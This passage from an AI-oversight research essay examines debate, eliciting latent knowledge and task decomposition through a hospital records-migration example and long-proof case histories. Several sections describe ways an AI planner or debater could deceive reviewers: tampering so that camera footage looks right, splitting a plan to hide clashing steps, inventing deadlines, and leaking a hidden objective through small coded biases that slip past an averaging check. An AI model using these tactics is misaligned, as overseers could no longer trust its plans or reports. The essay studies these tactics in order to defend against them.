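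Under the first theorem, if switching from asking to playing at one state makes the agent better off, it doesn't make the human worse off. This requires the agent and the human to be in a Markov potential game, where any change one side makes to its own behaviour changes its own payoff and a shared quantity by the same amount. It also requires that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human identical rewards, and the theorem is then true almost by definition.

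A second theorem covers whole sequences of actions, assuming shared rewards and at least one pair of policies that never leads to an unsafe action. Among such pairs, the one that needs the least oversight is stable, because neither side can reduce oversight by changing its own policy without risking safety. A test on a grid with patches of lava shows why it helps to learn from complete routes. The agent learned to ask at its third step, well before the lava, because its usual path would have led there. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, even though the human corrected the agent by choosing at random among actions that avoided immediate danger.

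The shared reward penalizes unsafe actions, so the designers have to specify which actions are unsafe in which states. In a second test, language models played both the agent and the human in 144 scenarios where an assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. After training, the agent asked for review at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. The researchers had marked the risky points in advance and set up the test so that asking combined with overseeing always prevented harm there. The result therefore shows that the models learned when to ask for review, but doesn't test how well they would review.

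## Analysis: can a fatal flaw be hidden in a plan as it can in an argument?

An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that both debaters know exists but can't find. A small change to the hospital's plan produces the same situation.

### One bad rule in 4,096

Suppose the new system stores drug doses in a different format, and Alice's plan converts them with 4,096 rules, one for each kind of prescription. Alice and Bob have both studied thousands of earlier conversions, and they can tell that exactly one rule will misplace a decimal point, but not which one. They can't show the judge why they believe this, because they are relying on a general impression of many cases. A pharmacist needs an hour to check a rule, and the hospital has 40 hours of pharmacists' time before it has to decide.

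Alice claims that every dose will be correct on Monday, and supports this with 4,096 leaves, one per rule. If one rule is bad and the pharmacists check 40 at random, there is a 99% chance that they will miss it. Bob can say only that each rule has a small chance of being the bad one.

Barnes and Christiano's definition also requires that the judge be unable to tell such an argument from an honest one. Suppose another supplier offers 4,096 rules that are all correct, and a dishonest Bob says that one of them is wrong but he doesn't know which. Alice may know from experience that Bob would have found a mistake if there were one, but Barnes and Christiano noted that a debater can't always convey an intuition that comes from seeing many examples. The pharmacists find 40 correct rules here too, so the judge can't tell the two suppliers apart. The conversion plan therefore meets the whole definition.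 A planner can similarly turn any obfuscated argument into an obfuscated plan by making the plan safe only if the argument's conclusion is true.

Unlike the reader of a proof, the hospital can guard against a flaw it hasn't found. A pharmacist could compare each converted dose with the old record before a nurse first uses it. The bad rule would still be there, unidentified, but it would no longer harm anyone. Bob could propose this check on Thursday without finding the flaw. Under the rules that Barnes and Christiano settled on, debaters argue about which answer is better, not about whether a claim is true, so a safer plan is a legitimate reply. A flawed proof that RSA-2048 is prime can't be rescued in a similar way, because the number is composite and no extra lemma would change that.

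Bob can suggest this remedy only because he knows what kind of flaw to expect. If he knew only that something would go wrong, he wouldn't know what to add.

### Four ways for a reviewed plan to fail

People might say of any failed plan that its flaw was hidden, but the word covers several different situations.

| What happened | Example | What Alice and Bob knew on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Neither could find the flaw | One conversion rule in 4,096 misplaces a decimal point | Both knew that there was a flaw, but not where |
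| The planner knew and didn't say | Erasing the old machines stops the pharmacy's logins | Alice knew exactly what would happen |
| Nobody could have known | The new system freezes the first time all twenty wards use it together | Neither had any evidence of it |
| Every step worked, but they combined badly | Copying starts on Friday and entries stop on Saturday | Both had all the facts they needed |

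Only the bad conversion rule is a clear case of obfuscation. No one was hiding anything about the system freeze, and there was no knowledge to extract. On Thursday, Alice and Bob could at best have estimated how often new systems fail under a full load, and more debate wouldn't have improved that estimate much.

The bad combination is closer to obfuscation. In Barnes and Christiano's experiments, some dishonest debaters made only true claims that were misleading together. The honest debater had to dispute one claim, but none was false. Barnes and Christiano solved this by adding a question to every round about which answer the claims support overall, so the honest debater could dispute that instead. In the hospital's case, Bob would accept that the copying is accurate and that entries stop on time, but deny that the two together save every record.

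This works if Bob knows which steps clash. A plan with 64 steps has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three. If both players know that some group causes harm but can't tell which, the combination is an obfuscated flaw like the bad rule, even if each step is simple.

### When the planner knows and doesn't say

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies the case of the silent planner through an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what a camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for actions that will rate well. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge the video alone. The video can look perfect even if the actions replace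 the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

The predictor must in some sense have the missing information, because otherwise it couldn't predict what a camera would show after someone tampered with it. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* considers a screen placed in front of the camera and argues that the problem is just that the predictor has learned what signs to look for and humans haven't.

As an obvious remedy, Christiano and his co-authors considered training a "reporter" to answer questions about what the predictor has worked out. People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answers, and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder ones. Christiano's group described two reporters that would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the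 video and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator scores higher, because it copies their mistakes.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a version of this. They define an answer as honest if it is the one that the system's own model of the world makes most probable. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

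- The evaluators never make a mistake during training.
- They would make mistakes in some situation outside training.
- The training method has no preference among systems that perform optimally in training.

The method may then produce a system that says what the evaluators would believe instead of what it believes. If the evaluators also make learnable mistakes during training, every system that performs optimally does this.

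The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible under perfect feedback, but not how likely it is. It covers only methods that depend on a system's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they suggest that feedback based on a system's internal workings might help. They assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, which may be optimistic for a very capable system.

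Debate adds an opponent, Bob, who may know as much as Alice. If she leaves the pharmacy's logins out of her plan, Bob can win by mentioning them, and a technician can confirm in a few minutes where the login service runs. So if Bob shares Alice's knowledge, debate should work better against a planner who stays silent about a problem than against an obfuscated plan, in which Bob has no specific flaw to point out.

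This depends on the judge being able to check what Bob reveals. Information is inaccessible if people can't check it directly and training a model to predict what they can check doesn't also lead it to report that information. For example, anyone can count on Tuesday how many errors the nurses reported on Monday, but it is much harder to check whether the nurses have stopped trusting the new system and now keep private notes. A model might need to know this to predict the number of reports, but it could predict that number accurately without ever mentioning the notes. If Alice and Bob argued about the notes and the judge could never find out who was right, both would do best by saying whatever sounded most believable.

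The hospital could ignore inaccessible information and judge plans only by results it can measure. It would then tend to approve plans that use up what it doesn't measure, such as the nurses' goodwill or the time technicians need to maintain the software.

### Restating the plan as a claim

Someone who thinks reviewing a plan is just reviewing an argument has a good reply to much of this. The planner can restate any plan as a claim about its results: "If the hospital carries out these steps, starting from Thursday's state, then by Monday the new system will hold every record, the old machines will be free and no patient will have been harmed."

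Alice can support that claim with one leaf per step, each giving the state before and after it. This makes it possible to locate errors again. For example, the clash between Friday's copying and Saturday's stop becomes a single false leaf, which describes the new system as complete when it isn't. Every method for checking arguments, including prover-estimator debate, then applies to plans.

The reply is correct, but it makes the leaves harder to judge. A technician can check that erasing the old system frees the machines. Because of the frame problem, however, the leaf must also include the claim that the erasure changes nothing else relevant, and the judge has to decide whether that is true.

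Splitting the claim doesn't help much. Alice could divide "nothing else relevant changes" into "nothing changes in the laboratory", "nothing changes in the billing office" and so on. However many departments she lists, she has to end with "and nothing changes anywhere else", which is just as open-ended as the original claim. The hospital could confirm that nothing changes in fifty departments and still lose the pharmacy's logins because nobody thought to list the pharmacy.

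A long enough search would find the false claim in the RSA-2048 argument, because its two claims together cover every possible factor. But if nobody recorded everything that depends on the old machines, more computing won't produce a complete list, and somebody has to go and look.

So if the restated plan fails because of something nobody considered, locating the error doesn't help the reviewer. The false leaf is the one that says nothing else will go wrong, as anyone could have guessed beforehand. Sound plans also contain this leaf, but in them it is true. Bob, who doesn't know of any flaw, can only estimate how often such leaves are false in similar plans.

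Many arguments also have leaves like this. For example, a review of drug trials depends on the assumption that no unknown bias affected all of them. So plans differ more from mathematical proofs than from arguments about the world, though a plan needs a new assumption of this kind for every step.

### What slack buys the reviewer

In a ρ-stable split, the conclusion is at most ρ times as likely to be wrong as its least certain sub-claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that ρ equals a quantity that mathematicians call fractional block sensitivity, which gives a way to calculate it:

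1. List every set of sub-claims that would overturn the conclusion if the answers to all of them were wrong.
2. Give each set a weight, so that the weights of the sets containing any one sub-claim add up to at most 1.
3. Make the total weight as large as possible. That total is ρ.

Suppose the new system runs on three servers and Alice claims that each will last the weekend. If the hospital needs all three, any single failure ruins the plan. Each server forms a set of its own with weight 1, so ρ = 3, the number of necessary parts. If any two servers are enough, it takes two failures to ruin the plan. There are three pairs and each server belongs to two of them, so each pair can have weight ½, and ρ = 1.5.

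| Servers needed | ρ | Highest possible chance of failure if each server has a 10% chance of failing | Chance of failure if they fail independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 30% | 27.1% |
| Any two | 1.5 | 15% | 2.8% |
| Any one | 1 | 10% | 0.1% |

The 15% is much higher than 2.8% because the definition allows for servers that always fail in pairs. Spare servers can't bring ρ below 1, since a power cut could stop all three at once.

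Small differences in ρ matter in a long plan because they multiply at every level. If Alice repeatedly halves a plan with 64 necessary steps until she reaches single steps, she needs six levels, with ρ = 2 at each. With d levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), which here is 1/2^7, or 1/128. Training needs on the order of 2^6 = 64 debates to tell honesty from lying, which is feasible. For a plan with about a million necessary steps, the reward falls to about one in two million, and the number of debates rises to about a million.

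A proof with 64 necessary lemmas has exactly the same figures, but a planner can change the plan. More evidence can make an argument more stable but can't make a false conclusion true, whereas adding a server can make it true that the wards will have working records on Monday. A reviewer who can't find the flaw in a plan can therefore send it back and ask for slack, meaning spare resources or second ways of reaching the goal.

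Redundancy can greatly increase Alice's guaranteed reward. Suppose she splits an 81-step plan into thirds four times. If every part is necessary, her guaranteed reward is 1/243. If any two of the three parts are enough at every level, it is 1/1.5^5, or about 1/8. Few real plans could have that much redundancy throughout, but a reviewer can ask for it where it matters most. With the 4,096 conversion rules, having pharmacists compare each dose with the old record makes the doses safe if either the rules or the pharmacists get them right. The judge can then concentrate on whether the pharmacists' procedure works.

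Slack can also protect against problems that appear nowhere in the tree. If the hospital kept the old machines running for another month as a backup for the records, the pharmacy's logins would keep working too, although nobody had planned for that. ρ doesn't include this benefit, because ρ depends only on the sub-claims Alice wrote down.

Slack costs money. It can also fail if the main system and the backup share a weakness, for example if the same bad rule processed both copies of the records. And it can create new problems, since a doctor using two systems may correct a dose in one and not in the other. If a planner tries to minimise cost, its most efficient plans are likely to be its least stable, because it will tend to remove every step and server that isn't necessary.

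### Is a plan easier to check than to make?

Researchers disagree about whether people could check the plans of very capable AI systems. Optimists point out that for many tasks, checking is easier than generating. For example, it is hard to write a timetable that suits 500 members of staff, but easy to confirm that a given timetable does. Reviewers can also compare several plans and ask other AIs to criticise them. They don't need one plan that solves everything, because AI systems could do much useful research in pieces that people can evaluate.

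The pessimistic view is that this ease disappears for plans powerful enough to matter most. A very capable system would consider options that no person would think of. Its plans would also work through markets, computer networks or living cells, which people don't understand well enough to predict a written plan's results. On this view, any plan that a person could fully check would be too weak to prevent a catastrophe.

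The timetable is easy to check because somebody has already listed its requirements. The hospital's plan is harder to check because its open-ended leaf requires a judge to be satisfied that the plan causes no serious harm of any kind. Finding hidden faults in a program without running it is similarly difficult, even for someone who could have written the program. So the optimists have a strong case when a plan has clear requirements or results that people can test easily, and the pessimists have one when people must approve a plan before any test.

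The planner's search makes checking harder still. Suppose one in 10,000 possible plans is harmful but looks better to reviewers than any sound plan. A reviewer who sees one plan at random has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing such a plan. But if a planner generates 10,000 plans at random and submits the one that reviewers would rate highest, it has a 63% chance of submitting a harmful plan, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

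Reviewers could reject every plan they don't understand, but they would lose good plans as well. Barnes and Christiano thought experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't write out a case that a layperson could verify. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that people could avoid the diamond problem by not building systems that choose incomprehensible plans, but they worried that such systems might work very well, which would give someone a strong incentive to build them anyway. But if reviewers judge only the results, they give the planner a reason to fake them.

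### Showing someone the plan

Reviewing a plan before anyone carries it out may be less safe than it seems, because presenting a plan is itself an action that affects what its readers do. A planner could word the plan to influence the managers who review it, for example by inventing a deadline that leaves no time for questions.

Whether this is a real danger depends on what the planner optimises. If a search program scores each plan only by the effects of carrying it out, and not by the effects of showing it to people, it won't select plans for their persuasiveness. The hospital could still receive a bad plan from such a program, but not one optimised to manipulate its readers.

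That distinction is hard to maintain once people give feedback. If they discard plans they dislike and train the system on the ones they approve, they select for plans that win approval. They will probably discourage the manipulation they notice and leave the kind they don't. In debate, approval is the explicit target because the judge's verdict decides the reward. Bob can earn that reward by exposing a false deadline, but he is also trying to influence the judge.

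## Analysis: who splits the plan into steps

A planner can also influence a review by deciding which steps each reviewer reads. Suppose the hospital revises its plan so that entries stop before copying starts, which saves the penicillin note. A contractor will collect the old disks on Sunday, so the planner moves the erasure to that morning.

| Step | Time | Department |
|---|---|---|
| Stop entries in the old system | Friday, 18:00 | Wards |
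| Copy the records | Friday, 20:00 | Records office |
| Switch the wards | Saturday, 8:00 | Wards |
| Erase the old system | Sunday, 10:00 | Computer services |
| Check the copy | Sunday, 14:00 | Records office |

If the copy is faulty, the hospital will find out four hours after destroying the originals. Suppose each department has a reviewer who reads only that department's steps. The records office's reviewer sees a copy followed by a check, and the computer services reviewer sees an erasure on Sunday, well after the copying. Both approve, because neither can see that the erasure comes before the check. If the reviewers divide the plan by day instead, the Sunday reviewer reads the erasure and the check one after the other and can spot the problem immediately.

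Dividing by day isn't always better. In the original plan, copying started on Friday but entries didn't stop until Saturday, so two reviewers would each have seen only half of the problem. The split by department would have missed it too. Giving one reviewer every step that uses the old system exposes both flaws, but somebody has to think of splitting the plan that way.

### Testing a boundary

The judge of an argument doesn't need to know who split it, because the judge can test whether the parts together imply the claim. If a proof that 5,040 is divisible by 60 leaves out the lemma that it is divisible by 4, the remaining lemmas, for 3 and 5, only show that it is divisible by 15.

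For a plan, the matching inference is that if each department's part is safe, the whole plan is safe. That is true only if no part interferes with another, and none of the departments' reviews cover that. The hospital could list what every step needs and changes, then have a program compare each pair of steps. This would catch the early erasure if someone had listed the old records as something the check needs. It wouldn't catch the loss of the pharmacy's logins, because they aren't on the list. So a reviewer can test whether a boundary between departments hides an interaction only if they already know the facts that cause it.

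*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a related objection about overseeing AI research. People could check the subtasks, but existing protocols can't combine the answers when they are uncertain and correlated. The revised version of prover-estimator debate does allow for correlated errors, by assuming the worst possible correlation.

Programs are easier to test than plans. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had models divide programs into smaller functions, and rejected any version whose outputs on test cases differed from the original's. The hospital can't test its weekend plan this way because it can't run the same weekend twice.

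Even in arguments, people often fail to notice a bad inference. The research organisation Ought (2020) ran a trial of factored cognition with Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and built a small tree of sub-claims and supporting quotations. A second expert added quotations against each step. Each judge saw only one step, and the organisers rejected a claim if the judges found any step in its tree weak.

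The trial produced 2,722 judgments on 49 trees. Judges who saw only a claim did no better than chance. With trees two levels deep, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. But the organisers chose the cut-offs for these figures afterwards, and with other cut-offs only 60% of the accepted claims were true.

With one of those looser cut-offs, the method accepted nine false claims. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One, for example, was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the politics was the reason for the excitement. The method also rejected 12 true claims, and mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to 8 of those rejections.

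### Five possible choosers

| Who splits the plan | Power over the review | What the chooser must know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner | Can put clashing steps in different parts | Only its own plan | Reviewers have to distrust the split as well as the steps |
| The human overseer | Can put suspicious steps together | Which steps might affect each other | Hours of work by someone who understands the whole plan |
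| A second model | The same as the overseer, but faster | The same as the overseer | It may have the same blind spots as the planner |
| A fixed template | Decides in advance which steps go together | Its designers must know where such plans usually fail | It misses unusual interactions |
| Several independent choosers | One can expose what another's split hides | Each must know the whole plan | A separate review for every split |

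A planner that hides a clash this way is hard to catch. Of the 52 ways to divide five steps into groups, 37 (71%) put the erasure and the check in different groups. A random split would usually separate them too, so the separation is little evidence of bad intent.

A template takes the choice of how to split the plan away from the planner. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes fixed splits as well suited to familiar processes, such as designing, coding, reviewing and testing software. Template designers can also build in checks for known weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) uses a fixed list of named subtasks for each task, though the same model does the work and grades itself on every subtask. A hospital that has moved records before could require one reviewer to read every step involving the old system. But a planner that knows the template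 can arrange its plan so that conflicting steps fall in different parts.

Using several splits quickly increases the number of reviews. Suppose a plan has 64 steps and a reviewer can handle eight at a time. One split takes eight reviews, and 224 of the 2,016 pairs of steps (11%) have both steps in the same review. Nine coordinated splits can cover every pair exactly once, but they take 72 reviews and still cover less than 10% of the groups of three. Choosers who work independently will probably cover fewer pairs, especially if they all divide the plan by department.

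*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides supervision by expertise but does not split the task. The method is meant for tasks that are hard to split and that no single expert can check in full. In the hospital's case, every department would read the entire plan and consider only whether it would harm that department. The technician who looks after the pharmacy's logins would see the erasure. With ten departments, the hospital would need ten full readings, and each department might assume that a clash between two others was someone else's responsibility.

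### When the chooser wants to win

Debate protocols assume that whoever splits a claim may be trying to win with a false one. In prover-estimator debate, Alice chooses the split, but parts that neither player can settle earn her nothing on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that an honest Alice needs to find only one stable way to split the claim. Unstable splits lose on average, so training should push her towards the stable one.

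Some of this carries over to plans. Bob reads the whole plan, so he sees every step even if the plan is split by department. He can point out that the erasure is at 10:00 and the check is at 14:00, and the judge only has to compare the two times. Separate reviewers working without Bob don't have this protection.

However, prover-estimator debate requires the answers to the sub-claims to settle the claim above them. A plan can be unsafe even if each department's part is safe, so Alice has to add a sub-claim that no part interferes with another. Bob can give this sub-claim a low probability without identifying a conflict, and Alice then has to defend it. This works well against a planner that chose its split to hide something. But an honest Alice with a sound plan has to defend the same sub-claim, and she may have no stable argument for it.

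In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) proposed a training method without an opponent. A very capable planner splits a task, a human-level AI solves and judges each part, and the planner combines the solutions. A program then checks whether the result is correct. The method relies on the hypothesis that a planner whose parts are all acceptable will also combine them acceptably, but they have not tested this.

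They illustrate the risk with an agent that has to book a restaurant every guest will like. Its three subtasks are asking a guest for preferences, finding a restaurant on everyone's list, and booking a table. In that order, the agent makes one booking. If it books before comparing the lists, it reserves a table at every restaurant anyone mentioned, which could mean 18 bookings for six guests with three choices each. Each subtask is still harmless on its own, and the guests still get a table they like.

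Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how the planner combines parts, for example by banning loops inside loops. Such a ban blocks the harmful version they wrote out, but the agent could still collect all the names in one loop and book them in another. They also suggest showing the judge a summary of the complete solution, which would help if the summary included the order of the steps.

The planner's reward in this proposal includes the sum of the judge's scores for the parts, so the planner might also gain by inventing extra parts. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) looked for similar padding in a model that writes practice tasks for an AI agent and earns a reward for declaring subtasks. The model didn't pad its tasks, although it had nothing to hide from a reviewer. It used fewer software calls on average, and a larger share of them contributed to the final task.

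### Choosing among correct arguments

A debater can also pursue a second aim without saying anything false. Holland and colleagues distinguish the debater's task, which is to win, from a "latent objective", which is any other effect she wants the debate to have. In their example, Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe. She can do this by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked about the cause.

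The model uses the protocol in which Alice states a probability at each random step and Bob can dispute it. A hidden fact Q is either +1 or −1. In each of T rounds, Alice estimates the true probability by sampling, then reports her estimate plus Δ × Q. This biases all her reports slightly upwards if Q is +1 and slightly downwards if Q is −1.

If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is again 150K, an honest Bob almost never has grounds to object, and Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the computation under debate outputs "yes". The information about Q in the transcript is at least proportional to h × min(1, Δ²T), where h is the initial uncertainty about Q in bits, so it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, until there is nothing left to reveal. For K = 1, Δ must be below 1/2,400, so revealing most of Q takes on the order of six million rounds.

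To address this, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average lean over the last W rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, but a constant lean doesn't, so this test catches any Δ of at least 1/(d√W). With a true claim, an honest Alice still wins at least three times in five, while an Alice who leans that much wins at most once in 150. The judge must do more work to check a longer window.

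Smaller leans still pass the check. Ignoring constants, a lean just below the limit reveals a share T/(d²W) of the hidden fact. For K = 1, that share becomes substantial once the debate is about 22,500 times as long as the window. Alice could also use a prearranged code to lean up in some rounds and down in others, and these leans would cancel out in the average. Holland and colleagues say their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied.

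Another of their examples is closer to splitting a plan. A program has to find any marked entry in a list, one half of which has three times as many marked entries as the other. Any marked entry is a correct answer, but the one it returns comes from the half with more of them three times out of four, so it reveals something about the list. A program could also send a signal by searching one half more often. Similarly, all 52 ways of grouping the hospital's steps describe the plan accurately, so checking each part for accuracy doesn't restrict which grouping the planner picks. But the theorems are about information that a debater leaks, so they don't measure how much a planner could conceal.

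### Experiments with different splitters

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways for a model to reason about 1,200 questions. In chain of thought, the model wrote its reasoning as continuous text. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote sub-questions and their answers in a single pass. In factored decomposition, it answered each sub-question in a separate context that didn't contain the original question.

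| Result | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answer changed when researchers added mistakes to the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contained a bias, such as a suggested answer | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

Answering the sub-questions separately protected the model from bias and made its final answer depend more on the steps it had written, but it also lowered accuracy by about four points. Similarly, a records-office reviewer who sees only two steps is less exposed to the planner's framing but can't see the erasure.

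Wen and colleagues compared three ways of splitting up faulty programs for competition problems: a fixed rule that put every loop and if-statement in its own function, GPT-4 with ordinary examples, and GPT-4 with examples of splits that had helped or hindered people who repaired programs. Thirty programmers took part, for a total of 177 hours. With the third method, non-experts fully repaired 63.3% of the programs and experts 90%, compared with 30.0% and 56.7% when the programs were not split.

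The researchers also had GPT-4 judge whether programs were correct. On one set of problems, its accuracy was 10.2% for unsplit programs, 30.0% for those split with the fixed rule, 32.7% with the ordinary examples and 42.9% with the examples from repairers. People asked which of two splits would be more helpful were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, given examples from earlier repairs, was right 62.5% of the time. This is a reason not to rely on an overseer's intuition about splits, at least for programs.

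More recent studies let a model choose how to split a question and which parts people answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split questions it had low confidence on, and asked people to answer the parts it was unsure about. People's accuracy rose by 10 points on factual questions, 25 on reading comprehension and 18 on very hard exam questions, with at most about 30 questions in each set. It didn't rise on three sets about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues think this was because the parts covered what a conversation was about, but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

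Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had the model explain how each part related to the purpose of the review. Overall accuracy was 64.5% with this help and 62.5% without it. But on questions that the model got wrong on its own, people's accuracy was 21.8% with help and 36.2% without it. People with help also caught slightly fewer unsafe robot plans. The researchers had no record of assigning people to the two conditions at random. The model also filled in most of the answers, including 96% on one dataset, so the split may not have caused people to miss its errors.

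Other researchers train splitters to help AI systems succeed at tasks rather than to help a reviewer find clashes. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a splitter for the quality and format of its sub-questions, which guide another model's training. In *StructRL* (2026), a language model divides a robot's kitchen tasks into subtasks. Replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with a weaker model in that role lowered the robot's success rate from 49.1% to 45.7%.

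*JHiMA-WebRL* (2026) used GPT-5.2-Codex to divide recordings into subtasks, which produced about 76,000 examples for training a splitter. The recordings showed people and AI agents using software on various platforms, and GPT-5.2-Codex could see every action and the screen that followed it. Anyone who splits the hospital's plan on Thursday, however, has to predict what each step will do.

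## Case histories: refereeing very long mathematical proofs

A referee checking a mathematical proof does not have to predict anything, because each step is only a claim that one statement follows from others. This makes long proofs the most favourable case for checking in parts. Referees can reuse a lemma once they have checked it, they can read the chapters in any order, and no one is affected while they read.

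### A missing case in 10,000 pages

Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry. Every finite group breaks down into finite simple groups, roughly as a whole number breaks down into primes. The classification theorem sorts all the finite simple groups into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Its proof fills more than 10,000 pages in several hundred papers by about 100 authors. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete.

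The proof sorts the groups into types and deals with each separately. Geoffrey Mason wrote about 800 pages on the quasithin groups, which are small in a technical sense, but he never finished or published the manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap with a new proof of about 1,200 pages, *The Classification of Quasithin Groups* (2004), and found no group missing from the list.

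For 21 years, mathematicians cited a theorem whose proof lacked a case. Referees could have correctly approved every published paper and still missed the gap, because it was in a manuscript that no journal had sent them. To find it, somebody had to compare the list of cases with the list of finished proofs.

Aschbacher argued in 2005 that nobody can write out such a long argument without error, but that mathematicians can almost always repair any single error. If one page in 1,000 contains an error, a 10,000-page proof has about ten, and the chance that it has none is about one in 22,000. Group theorists believe the theorem because they expect to be able to replace a faulty lemma with a sound one. Nobody should believe it if it were only as reliable as its weakest page. The stability measure ρ doesn't account for such repairs, because it rates a proof whose lemmas are all necessary as very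 fragile.

### A referee's question

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Cambridge in June 1993. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A journal divided his manuscript of about 200 pages among six referees. Nick Katz checked one of the chapters line by line that summer and emailed Wiles whenever he couldn't follow a step.

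Wiles answered most of the questions quickly, but one led him to a gap in the proof. He had used a construction to limit the size of an algebraic object, and it didn't give that limit in the case he needed. He worked on the problem for about a year, much of that time with his former student Richard Taylor. In September 1994, he saw that an approach he had abandoned could replace the construction. The corrected proof appeared in two papers in 1995, one of them written with Taylor, and it kept most of the original work.

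Katz asked why the step was true, and Wiles discovered that he couldn't say, so Katz didn't have to prove it false. That is easier than naming the flaw, as Bob must in an ordinary debate, but it depended on Wiles wanting his proof to be right. A dishonest author could have sent back another plausible paragraph.

### A dispute that never reached a simple step

The abc conjecture is about whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, those primes are 2 and 3, so r is 6, which is less than c. The conjecture is that for any exponent k above 1, only finitely many such sums have c greater than r^k.

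In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages long together, that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They rely on a theory he had developed largely alone, and for years many number theorists could neither follow the argument nor refute it. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days discussing it with him in Kyoto in March 2018. Their paper *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018) locates the problem in the proof of Corollary 3.12 in Mochizuki's third paper.

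Scholze and Stix maintained that if the argument's several copies of the real numbers are matched up consistently, the inequality Mochizuki needs becomes vacuous. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified his theory by treating objects as identical when the theory requires them to be distinct. The disagreement continued after a Kyoto journal published the papers in 2021. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor but had stepped aside from the decision.

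A debate is supposed to end at an inference that the judge can check without understanding the subject. Here, two experts singled out one corollary and argued about it face to face with the author. The disagreement narrowed to whether certain objects counted as the same, which depended on what the definitions meant, so a judge who didn't know the subject would have had no simple inference to check.

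### Why the first mistake matters

In Irving and colleagues' imagined debate about a proof thousands of pages long, Alice says that Lemma 23.8 is the *first* mistake. The word "first" matters because a lemma can be false even though its own proof contains no error.

In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three of the machine-written papers it had published the day before. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. Suppose Alice attacks one of the dependent papers. Bob replies that its theorem follows from the construction in the first paper. The judge checks that inference, finds it valid and sides with Bob, although the theorem has no proof.

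If Alice has to name the first mistake, she accepts everything before it. The judge then only has to decide whether this line follows from earlier lines that both players accept. Bob can't defend the line by citing another bad one, because any other bad line would have to come later.

The rule also makes Alice's job harder. To be sure that a lemma on page 1729 is the first mistake, she must know that the previous 1,728 pages are sound. If she has overlooked an error on page 300 and Lemma 23.8 follows validly from it, she loses even though the proof is false. And if both players know only that there is a mistake somewhere, as in an obfuscated argument, she can't use the rule at all.

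### Twelve referees and three gigabytes

In 1611, Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills a larger share of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The text reduced the problem to thousands of possible arrangements, and the programs ruled them out by solving about 100,000 optimisation problems.

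The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of 12 referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, to check Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. After four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy for the task. The journal published the paper in 2005.

Hales had already started a project called Flyspeck to have computers check the whole proof, which he expected to take about 20 person-years. He and 21 co-authors finished it in August 2014 and published an account in 2017. Checking one part of the proof, a large set of inequalities, took about 5,000 hours of processor time. While preparing for the computer check, Hales and colleagues published a list of corrections to the original text. The conjecture was true and the referees' judgement was sound, but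 after four years of work the 12 referees had still been only 99% certain.

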